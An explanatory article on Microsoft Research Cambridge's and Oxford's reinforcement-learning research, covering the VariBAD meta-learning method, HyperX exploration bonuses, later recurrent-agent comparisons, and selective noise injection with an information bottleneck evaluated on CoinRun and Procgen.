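# Microsoft Research Cambridge's reinforcement learning research on meta-learning and generalisation

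## The research group and the problem of acting in an unfamiliar environment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action in some environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Agents trained this way often do well in the environment where they trained but badly in one that is only slightly different. From about 2017, Katja Hofmann's group at Microsoft Research Cambridge, in England, worked on this weakness with Shimon Whiteson's group at the University of Oxford.

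The work centres on two methods from 2019. VariBAD trains an agent to infer, as it acts, which of many possible tasks it faces. Selective noise injection adapts regularisation to reinforcement learning. Regularisation is any change to training meant to stop a neural network from memorising its training data.

### The groups in Cambridge and Oxford

Hofmann and Whiteson knew each other's work long before these projects. Hofmann's personal page, *Katja Hofmann*, lists Maarten de Rijke and Whiteson as advisors for a doctorate at the University of Amsterdam and gives its subject as search engines that learn directly from their users. Hofmann later led Microsoft's Game Intelligence team, which used video games to test its machine learning research.

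Luisa Zintgraf, the main author of VariBAD, joined the research through a Microsoft scholarship. Microsoft Research's *PhD Scholarship Programme in EMEA* (2020) lists a project called "Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive User Interaction", with Zintgraf as the student and Whiteson at Oxford and Hofmann at Microsoft as supervisors. The Oxford record of Zintgraf's doctoral thesis, Zintgraf (2022), *Fast adaptation via meta reinforcement learning*, dates the scholarship to 2017 and lists a second Microsoft award from 2020. The project's stated mission was to develop technology that would let blind and visually impaired people query their surroundings. Its research questions included how an agent can learn with very little training on the task itself and how it can transfer knowledge to a new task. VariBAD addressed these two questions in a general form.

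Maximilian Igl, a doctoral student in Whiteson's group, did the work on selective noise injection during an internship at Microsoft Research Cambridge. The resulting paper, by Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, has seven authors, six of them at Microsoft. Whiteson appears only in the acknowledgements, for feedback. VariBAD, by contrast, has only one Microsoft author, Hofmann. The two groups collaborated closely, but they did not contribute equally to either method. People also moved between them. Whiteson's group, WhiRL, lists Kamil Ciosek among its postdoctoral researchers, and his affiliation on Igl's paper is Microsoft.

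In May 2019 the two groups advertised a joint postdoctoral post. The postdoc would report to Whiteson, work closely with Hofmann and spend one day a week at Microsoft, according to the University of Oxford's *Research Associate in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). One aim of the post was to train teams of cooperating agents. The other was transfer and meta-learning for games, so that a game-playing agent could cope with a new level or version of the game "without having to learn from scratch". Mingfei Sun took the post. Microsoft Research's *Reinforcement Learning for Gaming* lists the studio Ninja Theory as an industry partner.

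By March 2026, the Game Intelligence team had become part of a broader research area called People-Centric AI, which Hofmann co-leads, according to Microsoft Research's profile. Microsoft Research's *People Centric AI* still lists Game Intelligence among the area's projects, along with work on thinking tools and on how communities appear in AI-generated media.

### Tasks, policies and returns

Researchers in this field describe a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Zintgraf, Schulze and colleagues (2021), in *VariBAD*, the journal version of the paper, write an MDP as a list of seven items:

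M = (S, A, R, T, T₀, γ, H)

S is the set of states the environment can be in, and A is the set of actions. The reward function R gives the reward for a step, and the transition function T gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts. Both depend on the current state and action but not on anything earlier, which is what "Markov" means. T₀ gives the probability of each starting state. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the horizon H is the number of steps in an episode.

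A policy, π(a | s), is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In this work it is a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a probability for each action. The return is the sum of discounted rewards over an episode, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected return in one MDP. It starts without knowing R or T and may need millions of steps, which is acceptable when it will keep facing the same task.

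In meta-learning, an agent trains to perform well on new tasks drawn from a distribution, p(M). The tasks are MDPs with the same states and actions, and their reward and transition functions differ but share some structure. During meta-training, the agent practises on batches of tasks from this distribution. At test time it gets a new task from the same distribution and is scored on the return it collects while still finding out what the task is, so a long period of poor early performance lowers its score. Zintgraf and colleagues point out that the agent benefits from prior knowledge of related tasks and from representing its uncertainty about the current one.

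"Unfamiliar" therefore has a restricted sense in what follows. The particular task is new to the agent, but the kind of task is not.

### Two kinds of generalisation

Igl and colleagues distinguish two types of generalisation to unfamiliar environments, which they call robustness to uncertainty and feature robustness.

Robustness to uncertainty matters when the agent cannot observe something that affects the task's rewards or dynamics. For example, a robot arm may have to lift an object whose mass and friction cameras cannot show. The current state then does not contain enough information to choose the best action, so the agent has to act well under uncertainty or act in ways that reduce it. Igl and colleagues list meta-learning, of which VariBAD is an example, among the ways to train agents for this.

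Feature robustness matters when the rules are familiar but the observations, typically images, are new. For example, the next level of a platform game may have different colours and a different layout, though jumping works as before. Everything the agent needs is on the screen, but its network may have learned to rely on details of the training levels, such as a certain background, that happened to coincide with the right action. Selective noise injection addresses this problem.

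Igl and colleagues acknowledge that the two can occur together. One practical reason to distinguish them is that their remedies differ and sometimes conflict. Earlier researchers had found that smaller or simpler networks help in continuous control tasks with uncertain physics, since they overfit less to any single MDP, but that deeper networks do better with image observations. Hofmann also separated the topics in a tutorial at the NeurIPS conference in December 2019, presenting Igl's work under "Generalization" and meta-learning under a later heading, "Structure".

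Both lines of work use latent variables, which are short vectors of numbers that a network learns to produce and that do not appear in the data. The vector represents the task in VariBAD and the content of an observation in the best-performing version of selective noise injection.

### A hidden goal in a five-by-five grid

The problem of hidden rules is easiest to see in a small example that Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, the original conference paper, used to introduce their method. The agent stands in the bottom left corner of a grid of 5×5 cells. One cell is the goal, and the agent cannot see which. The goal may be anywhere except in the cells around the start, with equal probability. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. It receives −0.1 for a step that leaves it on any ordinary cell and +1 for a step that leaves it on the goal, again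 and again if it stays there. After 15 steps the agent returns to its corner while the goal remains where it was. Training aims at the total over four such episodes, or 60 steps. (The conference paper has 45, an arithmetic slip that the journal version corrects.)

Each goal position defines a separate MDP because it gives a different reward function, and the collection of positions is the task distribution. An agent that knew the position would go straight to it. If the goal were four steps away, the agent would collect −0.1 three times and +1 twelve times, for an undiscounted return of 11.7 per episode. An agent that never finds the goal gets −1.5.

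In place of that knowledge, the agent can have a belief, which is a probability for each possible task given everything it has observed so far. Suppose there are 20 cells where the goal could be, each with probability 1/20 at the start. The agent steps onto one of them and receives −0.1, a reward it would never get at the goal and always gets at the other cells. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, then sets the visited cell's probability to zero and divides each remaining 1/20 by 19/20, the probability of a miss, which gives 1/19. A second miss on a new cell raises the remaining probabilities to 1/18. When a step brings +1, the probability of that cell becomes 1 and the search is over.

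The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures the size of such a change, and more generally how far one probability distribution is from another. It is calculated by taking the logarithm of the ratio of the first distribution's probability to the second's for each outcome, then averaging these logarithms using the first distribution's probabilities as weights. It is zero when the distributions are identical. One miss changes the agent's belief very little, so the divergence of the new belief from the starting belief is only ln(20/19), about 0.05. If the first cell turns out to be the goal, no uncertainty remains and the divergence is ln 20, about 3.0. Both VariBAD and the best version of Igl's method use KL divergences as a term in training.

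### Planning with a belief

A Bayes-adaptive MDP, or BAMDP, makes the belief part of the problem. Its state is a pair (s, b), made up of the agent's situation in the environment and its current belief. At each step, the situation changes with probabilities averaged over the tasks the belief allows, and the belief changes by Bayes' rule. Rewards are averaged in the same way. With 20 candidates left, a step onto an unsearched cell has an expected reward of 1/20 × 1 + 19/20 × (−0.1) = −0.045, compared with a certain −0.1 for a cell already searched. With ten left, the expected reward for the unsearched cell rises to +0.01.

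The BAMDP is fully observable because its state includes the agent's uncertainty about the task. The aim is therefore the usual one of finding the policy with the highest expected return. This is the Bayes-optimal policy, the best available to an agent that does not know its task. It explores only as far as the information is expected to increase total reward in the time left, so the number of remaining steps matters a great deal, and information that arrives on the last step has no value. A policy that knew the task from the outset would do at least as well, so its return is an upper bound.

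In the grid, the Bayes-optimal policy is a systematic search. The agent moves through the cells that could still contain the goal, avoids revisiting cells, stops when it reaches the goal, and returns directly to it in later episodes. An agent that has not found the goal receives a reward of −0.1 wherever it goes, so searching is penalised no more than standing still, and the example tests only whether the agent searches in a good order. In healthcare and education, which Zintgraf and colleagues mention as motivation, trying something out can mean a worse treatment or a wasted lesson, so the agent has to weigh exploring against using what it already knows.

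The common shortcut is posterior sampling, which goes back to a 1933 proposal by William Thompson. The agent keeps a belief as before, but draws one task from it at random and acts for a while as if that task were the true one. Then it updates the belief and draws again. Planning is much easier because the agent only has to solve an ordinary MDP each time. In the grid, it picks one candidate cell, takes the shortest route there, and picks another if it finds nothing.

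Posterior sampling searches inefficiently because it picks one possible goal at a time. With 19 cells equally likely, the next draw may be a neighbouring cell or one at the far end of the grid, and the agent will cross cells it has already searched to get there. It never plans a route to cover many candidates, because it acts as if the goal it has drawn is the true one. Zintgraf and colleagues compared the strategies over six episodes, averaging over all goal positions. The Bayes-optimal agent matched an agent that knew the goal from the second episode onward, while posterior sampling needed six episodes to do so. The match in the second episode can only be approximate, because 15 steps are too few to visit every candidate, so some searches must continue into the second episode.

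Computing the Bayes-optimal policy is infeasible for all but the smallest problems. Two of the three reasons Zintgraf and colleagues give concern the agent's belief about the reward and transition functions. First, holding such a belief requires describing those functions with a manageable number of unknowns, and usually nobody knows the right description. In the grid, the unknowns are obviously the goal's coordinates, but for a walking robot the right choice is far from obvious. Second, updating the belief with Bayes' rule requires a sum over all possible tasks, which is easy for 20 cells and often impossible when the tasks form a continuum.

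The third obstacle is that even an agent with a perfect belief has to plan for every belief it might come to hold. Each of the 20 candidate cells is either ruled out or still open, which allows up to 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Combined with the 25 positions, that makes about 26 million states instead of the original 25. Many of them cannot occur within 60 steps, but the count doubles with every additional candidate cell, and if the unknown is a continuous quantity such as a target speed, there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Earlier exact and near-exact methods were therefore limited to small, discrete environments or a short list of possible tasks. VariBAD instead uses meta-training to learn an approximate belief update and a policy that chooses actions based on that belief, so the agent doesn't have to plan when it faces a new task.

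## VariBAD: learning to infer the task while acting

VariBAD (variational Bayes-adaptive deep RL) represents each task by a short latent vector instead of a full description of its reward and transition functions.

### Encoder, decoder and policy

Zintgraf and colleagues assume that all tasks in the distribution share one reward function and one transition function, and that a latent variable m accounts for the differences between tasks:

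Rᵢ(r | s, a, s′) ≈ R(r | s, a, s′; mᵢ)

Tᵢ(s′ | s, a) ≈ T(s′ | s, a; mᵢ)

Here i marks the task and s′ is the next state. In the grid example, m consists of five numbers. The agent never receives the goal's coordinates, even in training, so training alone determines what m represents. The agent then needs a belief about only five numbers, whereas a belief about the functions themselves could involve millions of parameters.

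The encoder is a recurrent network. At each step, it reads the latest action, reward and state and updates its memory of the history so far, hₜ. From this memory it outputs a mean and a variance for each component of m. These define a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution q(m | hₜ), which is the agent's approximate belief. If m has five components, the belief is a list of ten numbers. Large variances mean the agent is unsure which task it faces.

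The decoder predicts the reward and the next state from a value of m, a state and an action.

The policy, π(a | s, q(m | hₜ)), receives the current state along with the means and variances. Unlike the policy in posterior sampling, it therefore takes uncertainty into account, so it can learn to search while the variances are large and head straight for the goal once they are small.

### The training bound

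The encoder and decoder form a variational auto-encoder. In such a pair, the first network compresses data into a distribution over a short vector and the second reconstructs the data from a sample. Training should make the decoder assign a high probability to the trajectory τ, the full sequence of states and rewards in a task, given the agent's actions. Calculating that probability exactly would require an integral over all values of m, so Zintgraf and colleagues maximise a lower bound. They write the probability as an average over the encoder's distribution q, then move the logarithm inside the average, which can only lower the value:

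log p(τ) = log E_q[p(τ, m) / q(m | hₜ)] ≥ E_q[log p(τ, m) − log q(m | hₜ)]

Splitting p(τ, m) into p(τ | m) · p(m) gives the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBOₜ = E_q[log p(τ | m)] − KL(q(m | hₜ) ‖ p(m))

The first term rewards good predictions. The encoder receives only the history up to step t, but the decoder has to predict the whole trajectory, including later steps. Suppose the agent in the grid has found nothing by step 5 and reaches the goal at step 12. Training then scores the belief from step 5 on how well the decoder can use it to predict the +1 at step 12. The first five steps don't reveal which unvisited cell holds the goal, so over many practice tasks, the best the encoder can do is produce a belief from which the decoder predicts some chance of reward at every unvisited cell and none at the visited ones.

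The second term is the KL divergence between the belief and a prior, p(m), and it penalises beliefs that move far from that prior. VariBAD uses the previous step's belief, q(m | hₜ₋₁), as the prior, except at the very start, when it uses a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Bayes' rule likewise uses the belief after one observation as the starting point for the next. Because of the penalty, changing the belief is worthwhile only if it improves the predictions enough.

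The full objective adds the expected return J to the bounds for every step:

L = E_p(M)[J + λ Σₜ ELBOₜ]

The number λ sets the weight of prediction against reward. The reward term could also change the encoder, because the policy takes the encoder's output as input. Zintgraf and colleagues block the reward gradients from reaching the encoder, and update the policy and the auto-encoder in turn. They train the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. PPO goes over each batch of experience several times, and if reward gradients reached the encoder, every pass would need freshly computed beliefs. Blocking the gradients avoids this, removes the need to tune λ, and prevents the two objectives from changing the encoder in conflicting ways. When the researchers let the gradients through on two tasks, training took about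 66% longer, and performance rose slightly on one task and fell on the other.

In VariBAD's equations, the decoder predicts both states and rewards, but Zintgraf and colleagues trained only the reward half for all the simulated-robot tasks described below. They found that this worked better even for a walking robot whose physics varied from task to task. They also list state prediction as switched off for the grid. The published results therefore give little evidence about how well VariBAD learns a model of unfamiliar dynamics.

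At test time the decoder is not used and all the weights stay fixed. After each step, the encoder updates the belief using the new state, action and reward, and the policy chooses the next action. The agent adapts only through these changes in the belief, so the environment must still supply rewards after training.

### Which parts of the bound matter

Zintgraf and colleagues tested the design by changing one part of the bound at a time on three tasks, including the grid. When the decoder had to reconstruct only the past, performance fell. In the grid, this version predicted almost no reward anywhere until the agent had found the goal. That prediction was correct for visited cells, and training never penalised it for being wrong about unvisited ones. When the decoder had to predict only the future, the agent performed well, but its beliefs included rewards at cells it had already searched.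 These errors had little effect because the agent seldom returned to those cells. Only the version that decoded both past and future predicted low reward for searched cells and high reward for the rest.

Replacing the moving prior with a fixed standard Gaussian made little difference in two of the tasks but clearly hurt performance in the third, where rewards were sparse. In the grid, the agent oddly became less certain after it had found the goal, because the KL penalty kept pulling its belief back towards the fixed Gaussian. Without the KL penalty, the variances collapsed to zero and performance fell slightly. The size of m mattered little as long as it had more than two components, and even 1,000 components reduced performance in the grid only slightly.

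### Results in the grid and on a semicircle

From the third episode onward in the grid, VariBAD matched an agent that knew the goal. It reached that level one episode later than the Bayes-optimal policy and much sooner than posterior sampling. Its learned beliefs had the right shape, though the predicted chances of reward were generally a little too high.

The main comparison was with RL², an earlier method in which a recurrent network adapts through its memory and trains on reward alone. VariBAD without its decoder and latent variable is essentially RL². Four of 20 VariBAD training runs, each from a different random seed, found the exact Bayes-optimal solution, while no RL² run did. The remaining runs of both methods came very close, so the gap in return was small. The methods differed more clearly when Zintgraf and colleagues let the agents continue past the four episodes they had trained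 for. RL²'s performance dropped, probably because its 128-number memory drifted, while VariBAD's belief stayed stable once it had converged on a goal.

A second navigation task compares VariBAD with PEARL, a meta-learning method that works much like posterior sampling. The goal lies somewhere on a semicircle, and the agent receives a reward only when it is close to the goal. VariBAD learned to walk along the arc until it found the goal. PEARL could check only one guess per episode and needed many more episodes.

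### Results on simulated robots

The larger tests used MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In six sets of tasks, a simulated ant, cheetah, humanoid or walker had to find out which direction, speed or goal position earned reward, or adapt to changed physics. These tests also compared variBAD with E-MAML and ProMP, which adapt by updating the policy's weights with gradient steps on experience from the new task.

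Only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode. VariBAD had the higher return on five of the six sets and tied with RL² on the cheetah's target speeds. On several sets, it came close to an agent that was given the task description. PEARL performed well only from the third episode. Scoring the first episode favours VariBAD, since PEARL, E-MAML and ProMP are designed to perform well after a period of data collection. PEARL also needed far less experience in training, because it reuses old data.

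These tasks require little exploration. The agent receives a reward at every step, and three of the six sets contain only two tasks, running forwards or backwards, so a few steps are enough to identify the task. The results show that VariBAD can control complicated bodies while it identifies the task, but they hardly test its ability to explore.

Meta-World ML1 is a harder benchmark in which a robot arm has to reach a position, push an object, or pick up an object and place it. The target position varies, and the agent has to discover it. The table gives success rates in percent and the episode in which each method was scored. MAML, the method that E-MAML and ProMP build on, learns starting weights that should need only a few gradient steps to adapt to a new task.

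| Task | VariBAD (episode 1) | RL² (episode 10) | PEARL (episode 10) | MAML (episode 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 100 | 45 | 38 | 48 |
| Push | 100 | 87 | 71 | 74 |
| Pick-Place | 29 | 24 | 28 | 12 |

VariBAD solved Reach and Push completely in its first episode. But Zintgraf and colleagues took the figures for the three baselines from the 2019 paper that introduced Meta-World, so its lead over them may partly reflect differences in code and tuning. All three baselines did worse on Reach than on Push, although Reach is the simpler task, which is one reason to suspect this. VariBAD's average for Pick-Place is also misleading, because it learned the task almost perfectly in six of 20 runs and learned nothing in the other 14.

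### Too little exploration during training

The 14 failed runs suggest a weakness in how VariBAD trains. An agent can learn a good search strategy only if it finds rewards during meta-training, and VariBAD relies on random variation in its actions to find them. Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues (2020), again including Hofmann and Whiteson, proposed a remedy called HyperX in *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning*. HyperX adds two bonuses to the reward during meta-training.

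The first bonus rewards novelty. A fixed network with random weights turns each pair of state and belief into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list for the pairs the agent has visited. Large prediction errors indicate unfamiliar pairs. Because the pair includes the belief, a familiar state counts as new when the agent reaches it with new information. Early in training the beliefs are meaningless, so the second bonus encourages the agent to visit states where the decoder still predicts rewards or transitions badly. Both bonuses shrink to zero over training.

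The effect appears in a modified cheetah task, where the cheetah receives a reward for running in the correct direction only after it has moved more than five units from its start. VariBAD had an average return of −1.1, RL² −0.7 and HyperX 819.6. Better inference alone would not have solved the problem. An agent given the exact belief, which is easy to calculate with two possible directions, scored −3.0 without a bonus and 824 with the novelty bonus.

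HyperX helped less on Pick-Place, the benchmark that had exposed the weakness. Average success rose from 29% to 43%, and nine of 20 runs learned the task, but that is only three more than without the bonuses and could easily be chance. When the arm was rewarded only for success, one run in 20 learned anything, with or without the bonuses. Zintgraf and colleagues suspect that 150-step episodes are too short for the arm to discover both halves of the task.

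### The challenge from simpler recurrent agents

In principle, VariBAD has no advantage over RL². *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) explains that a policy can solve the meta-learning problem with access to either the full history or the belief, which keeps everything in the history that is relevant to choosing an action. VariBAD's decoder is meant to make this solution easier to learn, but later experiments have weakened the case that it does.

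Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, argued that researchers had compared their specialised methods with badly built recurrent agents. (A POMDP is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the full state.) Ni and colleagues' own agent used separate recurrent networks for the policy and the value estimate, and training algorithms that reuse old experience. It roughly matched or beat specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments. It clearly beat the original VariBAD on the cheetah's directions but did worse on the ant and the humanoid. Ni and colleagues attributed the losses to their training algorithms, which do worse than PPO on those two bodies even when the agent knows the task. The choice of algorithm may also have helped their agent win on the cheetah, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of VariBAD's decoder.

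Beck, Xiong and colleagues (2023), from Whiteson's own group, ran a more direct test in *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL*. They objected that Ni's team had tuned the recurrent agent more than its rivals, so they tuned every method with five learning rates and three seeds per rate. They also gave the recurrent agent a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, so that its memory generates the policy's weights at each step. They trained this agent on reward alone and compared it with several methods that infer the task, including a version of VariBAD that also used a hypernetwork.

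The recurrent hypernetwork had the highest return on all three versions of the five-by-five grid, including one the authors designed to favour task inference. It won by a wide margin on the tasks that varied the cheetah's or the ant's direction, and roughly tied on the walker and the tasks that varied the cheetah's speed. It also beat VariBAD on a memory test in Minecraft. Adding a task-inference objective to the hypernetwork agent lowered its return in the grid.

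Plain RL² still performed poorly in these experiments, as it had in the original VariBAD results, partly because its policy received the current state only through the recurrent memory. Passing the state to the policy directly, as VariBAD does, closed much of the gap. Most tests used only three seeds, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the results are evidence that an agent can adapt well without an explicit belief.

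An explicit belief still has other uses. Researchers can inspect it to see which tasks the agent considers possible, and HyperX depends on it. With the novelty bonus calculated from RL²'s memory instead, the agent scored 477 on the modified cheetah task, compared with 819.6 for HyperX. RL² has no decoder, so it could not use the second bonus.

### Tasks outside the training distribution

In all of these results, the test tasks are new but of the same kind as the training tasks. If the kind of task changes, Zintgraf and colleagues expect the encoder's belief to be wrong, because the encoder learned its prior and its updates from the training tasks. They also expect the policy to fail, because it has not learned to act on beliefs it never received in training. In the grid training tasks, for example, the goal is never next to the starting corner. If it were placed there at test time, the agent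 could receive +1 on its first step, which never happened in training.

The researchers suggest further training on the new tasks, or planning with the decoder. They also suggest that large decoder errors could warn that the agent is in a situation unlike those it trained on. The VariBAD papers do not test these ideas.

The survey by Beck and colleagues describes this as a general trade-off. MAML and similar methods adapt by ordinary gradient steps, which can keep improving a policy on a task unlike any in training, but they typically need many episodes. Methods that learn the whole adaptation procedure are much faster on familiar kinds of task but less reliable on others. The Meta-World ML10 benchmark trains a robot arm on ten tasks and tests it on five different ones. In the hypernetwork study, VariBAD with a hypernetwork succeeded in only 13.87% of test attempts and the recurrent hypernetwork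 in only 17.22%, and results varied too much between runs to show which was better.

### Bayes-adaptive training for language models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) later applied the Bayes-adaptive framework to language models in *Beyond Markovian*, to examine why a model that reasons step by step should ever backtrack and try another approach. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best policy for a known MDP never needs to backtrack, and a model can score well in training by memorising solutions. But if the model is uncertain which answer is right, a failed attempt gives it useful information.

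Their method, BARL, samples several candidate answers to each training problem and treats each as a possible MDP in which that answer earns the reward. Each candidate is weighted by the probability the model assigns to its answer given the reasoning so far, and by how well the rewards expected under that candidate match those observed. The training signal for each reasoning step is the weighted average of its value across the candidates, so the model learns to drop an approach when the evidence no longer supports it.

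In a small test, the model earned a reward for repeating a token from the prompt exactly three times, with different tokens in training and testing. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning memorised the training answers and failed on the new tokens, while one trained with BARL learned to eliminate possibilities until it found the right one. On mathematics problems, models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters were more accurate overall when trained with BARL than with the standard method, GRPO, and used up to 50% fewer tokens. How often a model backtracked was not strongly related to how well it did.

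Zhang and colleagues also prove that an adaptive policy can have an exponentially higher expected return than the best non-adaptive one. With four equally likely answers, a fixed policy succeeds a quarter of the time, while a policy that learns from each failure always succeeds eventually. The proof assumes that the policy receives a reward signal for each answer it tries. VariBAD's agents get rewards at test time, but BARL's language models get none and have to judge from their own reasoning whether an attempt has failed.

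## Selective noise injection: regularising an agent without spoiling its data

Selective noise injection deals with unfamiliar images, rather than the hidden rules that VariBAD deals with. A network that trains on a few hundred levels of a game can memorise them. Memorisation is also a problem in supervised learning, where a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, and many of the standard remedies add noise during training. Dropout, for example, sets some of a layer's activations to zero at random on each pass, so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Batch normalisation adds noise because it rescales activations by the mean and variance of the current batch of examples, which differ slightly from batch to batch.

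In supervised learning, this noise does not affect the data. But a reinforcement learning agent collects its data by acting, and Igl and colleagues identified three ways the noise can then do harm.

### How noise disrupts training

First, noise in the policy network can make the agent take bad actions it would otherwise avoid. In a platform game, one mistimed jump may end the episode before the agent reaches later rewards.

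The second is a noisy value estimate. Igl and colleagues worked with actor-critic methods, which train a policy (the actor) together with an estimate V(s) of the return to expect from each state (the critic). The critic is used to calculate an action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than expected:

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

If V is noisy, so is the advantage, and the agent gets unreliable feedback on its actions. The critic also learns from its own estimate of the next state's value, so the noise affects its training too.

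The third concerns the ratio at the centre of PPO. Because PPO goes over each batch of experience several times, the current policy π moves away from π_old, the version that chose the actions. PPO corrects for this with the ratio of the two probabilities:

c = π(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

It then maximises the average of

min(c · A, clip(c, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" keeps c between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, PPO gains nothing by raising the probability of a good action once c has passed 1.2. This is how it limits the size of each update.

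Dropout can push the ratio past the limit before any learning has happened. Suppose that when the agent acted, the dropout mask (the random choice of activations to set to zero) gave the action a probability of 0.25. In the update, a new mask gives the same action a probability of 0.5, so the ratio is 2 although the weights are unchanged. PPO takes the smaller of 2A and 1.2A, where A is the advantage. If A is positive, the smaller is 1.2A, which doesn't depend on the weights, so its gradient is zero and the agent learns nothing from an action that worked well. If A is negative, the smaller is 2A, and the sample counts twice as much as it should.

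### Suspending the noise

Selective noise injection, or SNI, turns the noise off while the agent collects data and when the critic estimates values. The noise stays on only in part of the policy update. If a bar marks a noise-free version and G(π_old, π, V) is the policy gradient calculated from a data-collecting policy, a current policy and a critic, the SNI gradient is

G_SNI = λ · G(π̄_old, π̄, V̄) + (1 − λ) · G(π̄_old, π, V̄)

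The ratio in the first term starts at exactly 1. The second term uses a noisy current policy, which regularises the agent but makes the ratio noisy again. The weight λ balances the two terms. Both use the same batch of experience, so the agent doesn't have to collect more data.

"Noise-free" refers only to the regularisation noise, and the agent still picks its actions at random according to the policy's probabilities. Igl and colleagues found that turning dropout off completely worked less well than drawing one mask and freezing it for a whole batch of experience. Dropout therefore still has some regularising effect at λ = 1.

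Hausknecht and Wagener (2022), in *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of mismatched masks directly. Their method keeps dropout on while the agent acts, saves the mask used at each step, and reuses it for that step in the update. On a simulated cheetah, with 10% of activations dropped, PPO reached 61% of its dropout-free score when the update drew fresh masks and 95% when it reused the saved ones. With half of the activations dropped, it reached 7% and 55%. A2C, a simpler actor-critic method without clipping, scored almost nothing on the simulated robots with fresh masks but trained stably with saved ones. With fresh masks, an action that was likely when the agent took it can be nearly impossible under the update's mask, which makes A2C's gradient explode.

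The results on Atari games were less clear. In Breakout, PPO did better with fresh masks when half of the activations were dropped. These experiments support the diagnosis of the noisy ratio, but they don't show that dropout helps agents generalise, because Hausknecht and Wagener trained and tested in the same environments. They also noticed that the published code for CoinRun, the main benchmark in Igl's paper, already contained a form of consistent dropout that its developers had not mentioned. Igl's frozen mask follows that code.

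### The information bottleneck actor-critic

Igl and colleagues combined SNI with a second idea, the information bottleneck actor-critic, or IBAC. An encoder turns each observation s into a Gaussian distribution p(z | s) over a latent variable z. The policy q(a | z) and the critic receive a sample of z instead of the image. The policy part of the loss is

L = −E[log q(a | z) · A] + β · KL(p(z | s) ‖ N(0, I))

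The first term makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. The second penalises the encoder when its output differs from a standard Gaussian, N(0, I), which is the same for every image and so carries no information. For a component of z with mean μ and variance σ², the penalty before weighting by β is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A component with mean 0 and variance 1 adds no penalty, while one that carries a clear signal, with mean 2 and variance 0.1, adds about 2.7. Encoding the colour of the background is therefore worthwhile only if it improves the choice of actions enough to outweigh the penalty.

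Igl and colleagues expected compression to help most at the start of training. At that stage the agent sees mostly the first few screens of each level, and with so little variety, an irrelevant detail can easily coincide with success. They first tested this on artificial classification data in which two patterns indicated the correct label, but only one also appeared in the test data. With few examples, models trained with the bottleneck relied on the shared pattern more than those trained with the other regularisers. The theory behind this is a worst-case bound, which they acknowledge doesn't guarantee good features when the data keep changing, as they do in reinforcement learning.

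With SNI, the noise-free version of IBAC uses the mean of z instead of a sample. At λ = 1 the policy never receives a noisy z, so the bottleneck only penalises large activations. Comparing λ = 1 with λ = 0.5 therefore tests whether the noise itself is useful.

### Results in Multiroom and CoinRun

Multiroom is a grid world with one to three rooms in a row. The agent has to open the connecting doors and reach a green square as quickly as possible. Every episode has a new random layout, so there is no separate test set, and an agent can learn only if what it picks up in one layout helps in others. Averaged over 30 seeds, IBAC with SNI solved 43% of the two-room layouts and 21% of the three-room ones. The other agents solved under 3% of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room ones. SNI slightly hurt performance in single rooms, apparently because some extra randomness is useful there.

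CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agents were trained on 500 levels and tested on new levels of the highest difficulty. All of them, including the baseline, used two regularisers that add no noise to the network: weight decay, which keeps the weights small, and data augmentation, which covers random patches of the image with random colours.

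Most of the regularisers that Igl and colleagues added to this baseline lowered the test score. Batch normalisation lowered it most. The best earlier CoinRun agent had used it alongside the other two, so leaving it out was enough to beat the previous record. SNI reduced the damage from dropout but did not bring the agent up to the baseline. IBAC with SNI clearly beat the baseline, and λ = 0.5 beat λ = 1, which suggests the noise is useful in this combination. With dropout, the agent learned fastest at λ = 1, probably because dropout disturbs the ratio much more than the bottleneck does.

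These results come from only three seeds and depend on the other regularisers. Without weight decay and data augmentation, IBAC learned quickly, but its test score declined as training went on. In CoinRun, SNI made noise less harmful, but adding noise was worthwhile only when SNI was combined with the bottleneck.

### Later comparisons on Procgen

Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, became the standard benchmark for this kind of generalisation. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compared several methods on it. They trained agents on 200 levels of each game, with ten seeds. The table gives average scores as a percentage of plain PPO's.

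| Method | Main idea | Training levels | Test levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBAC-SNI | information bottleneck with selective noise | 103.4 | 102.9 |
| Mixreg | train on mixtures of observations | 104.2 | 114.6 |
| PLR | replay the levels with most left to learn | 106.7 | 128.3 |
| UCB-DrAC | data augmentation | 118.9 | 139.7 |
| PPG | separate training phases for policy and value | 144.5 | 152.2 |
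| IDAAC | separate networks for policy and value | 132.2 | 163.7 |

IBAC-SNI's advantage of about 3% over PPO on test levels is well within the variation between seeds. The large gain in CoinRun did not carry over to the wider set of games.

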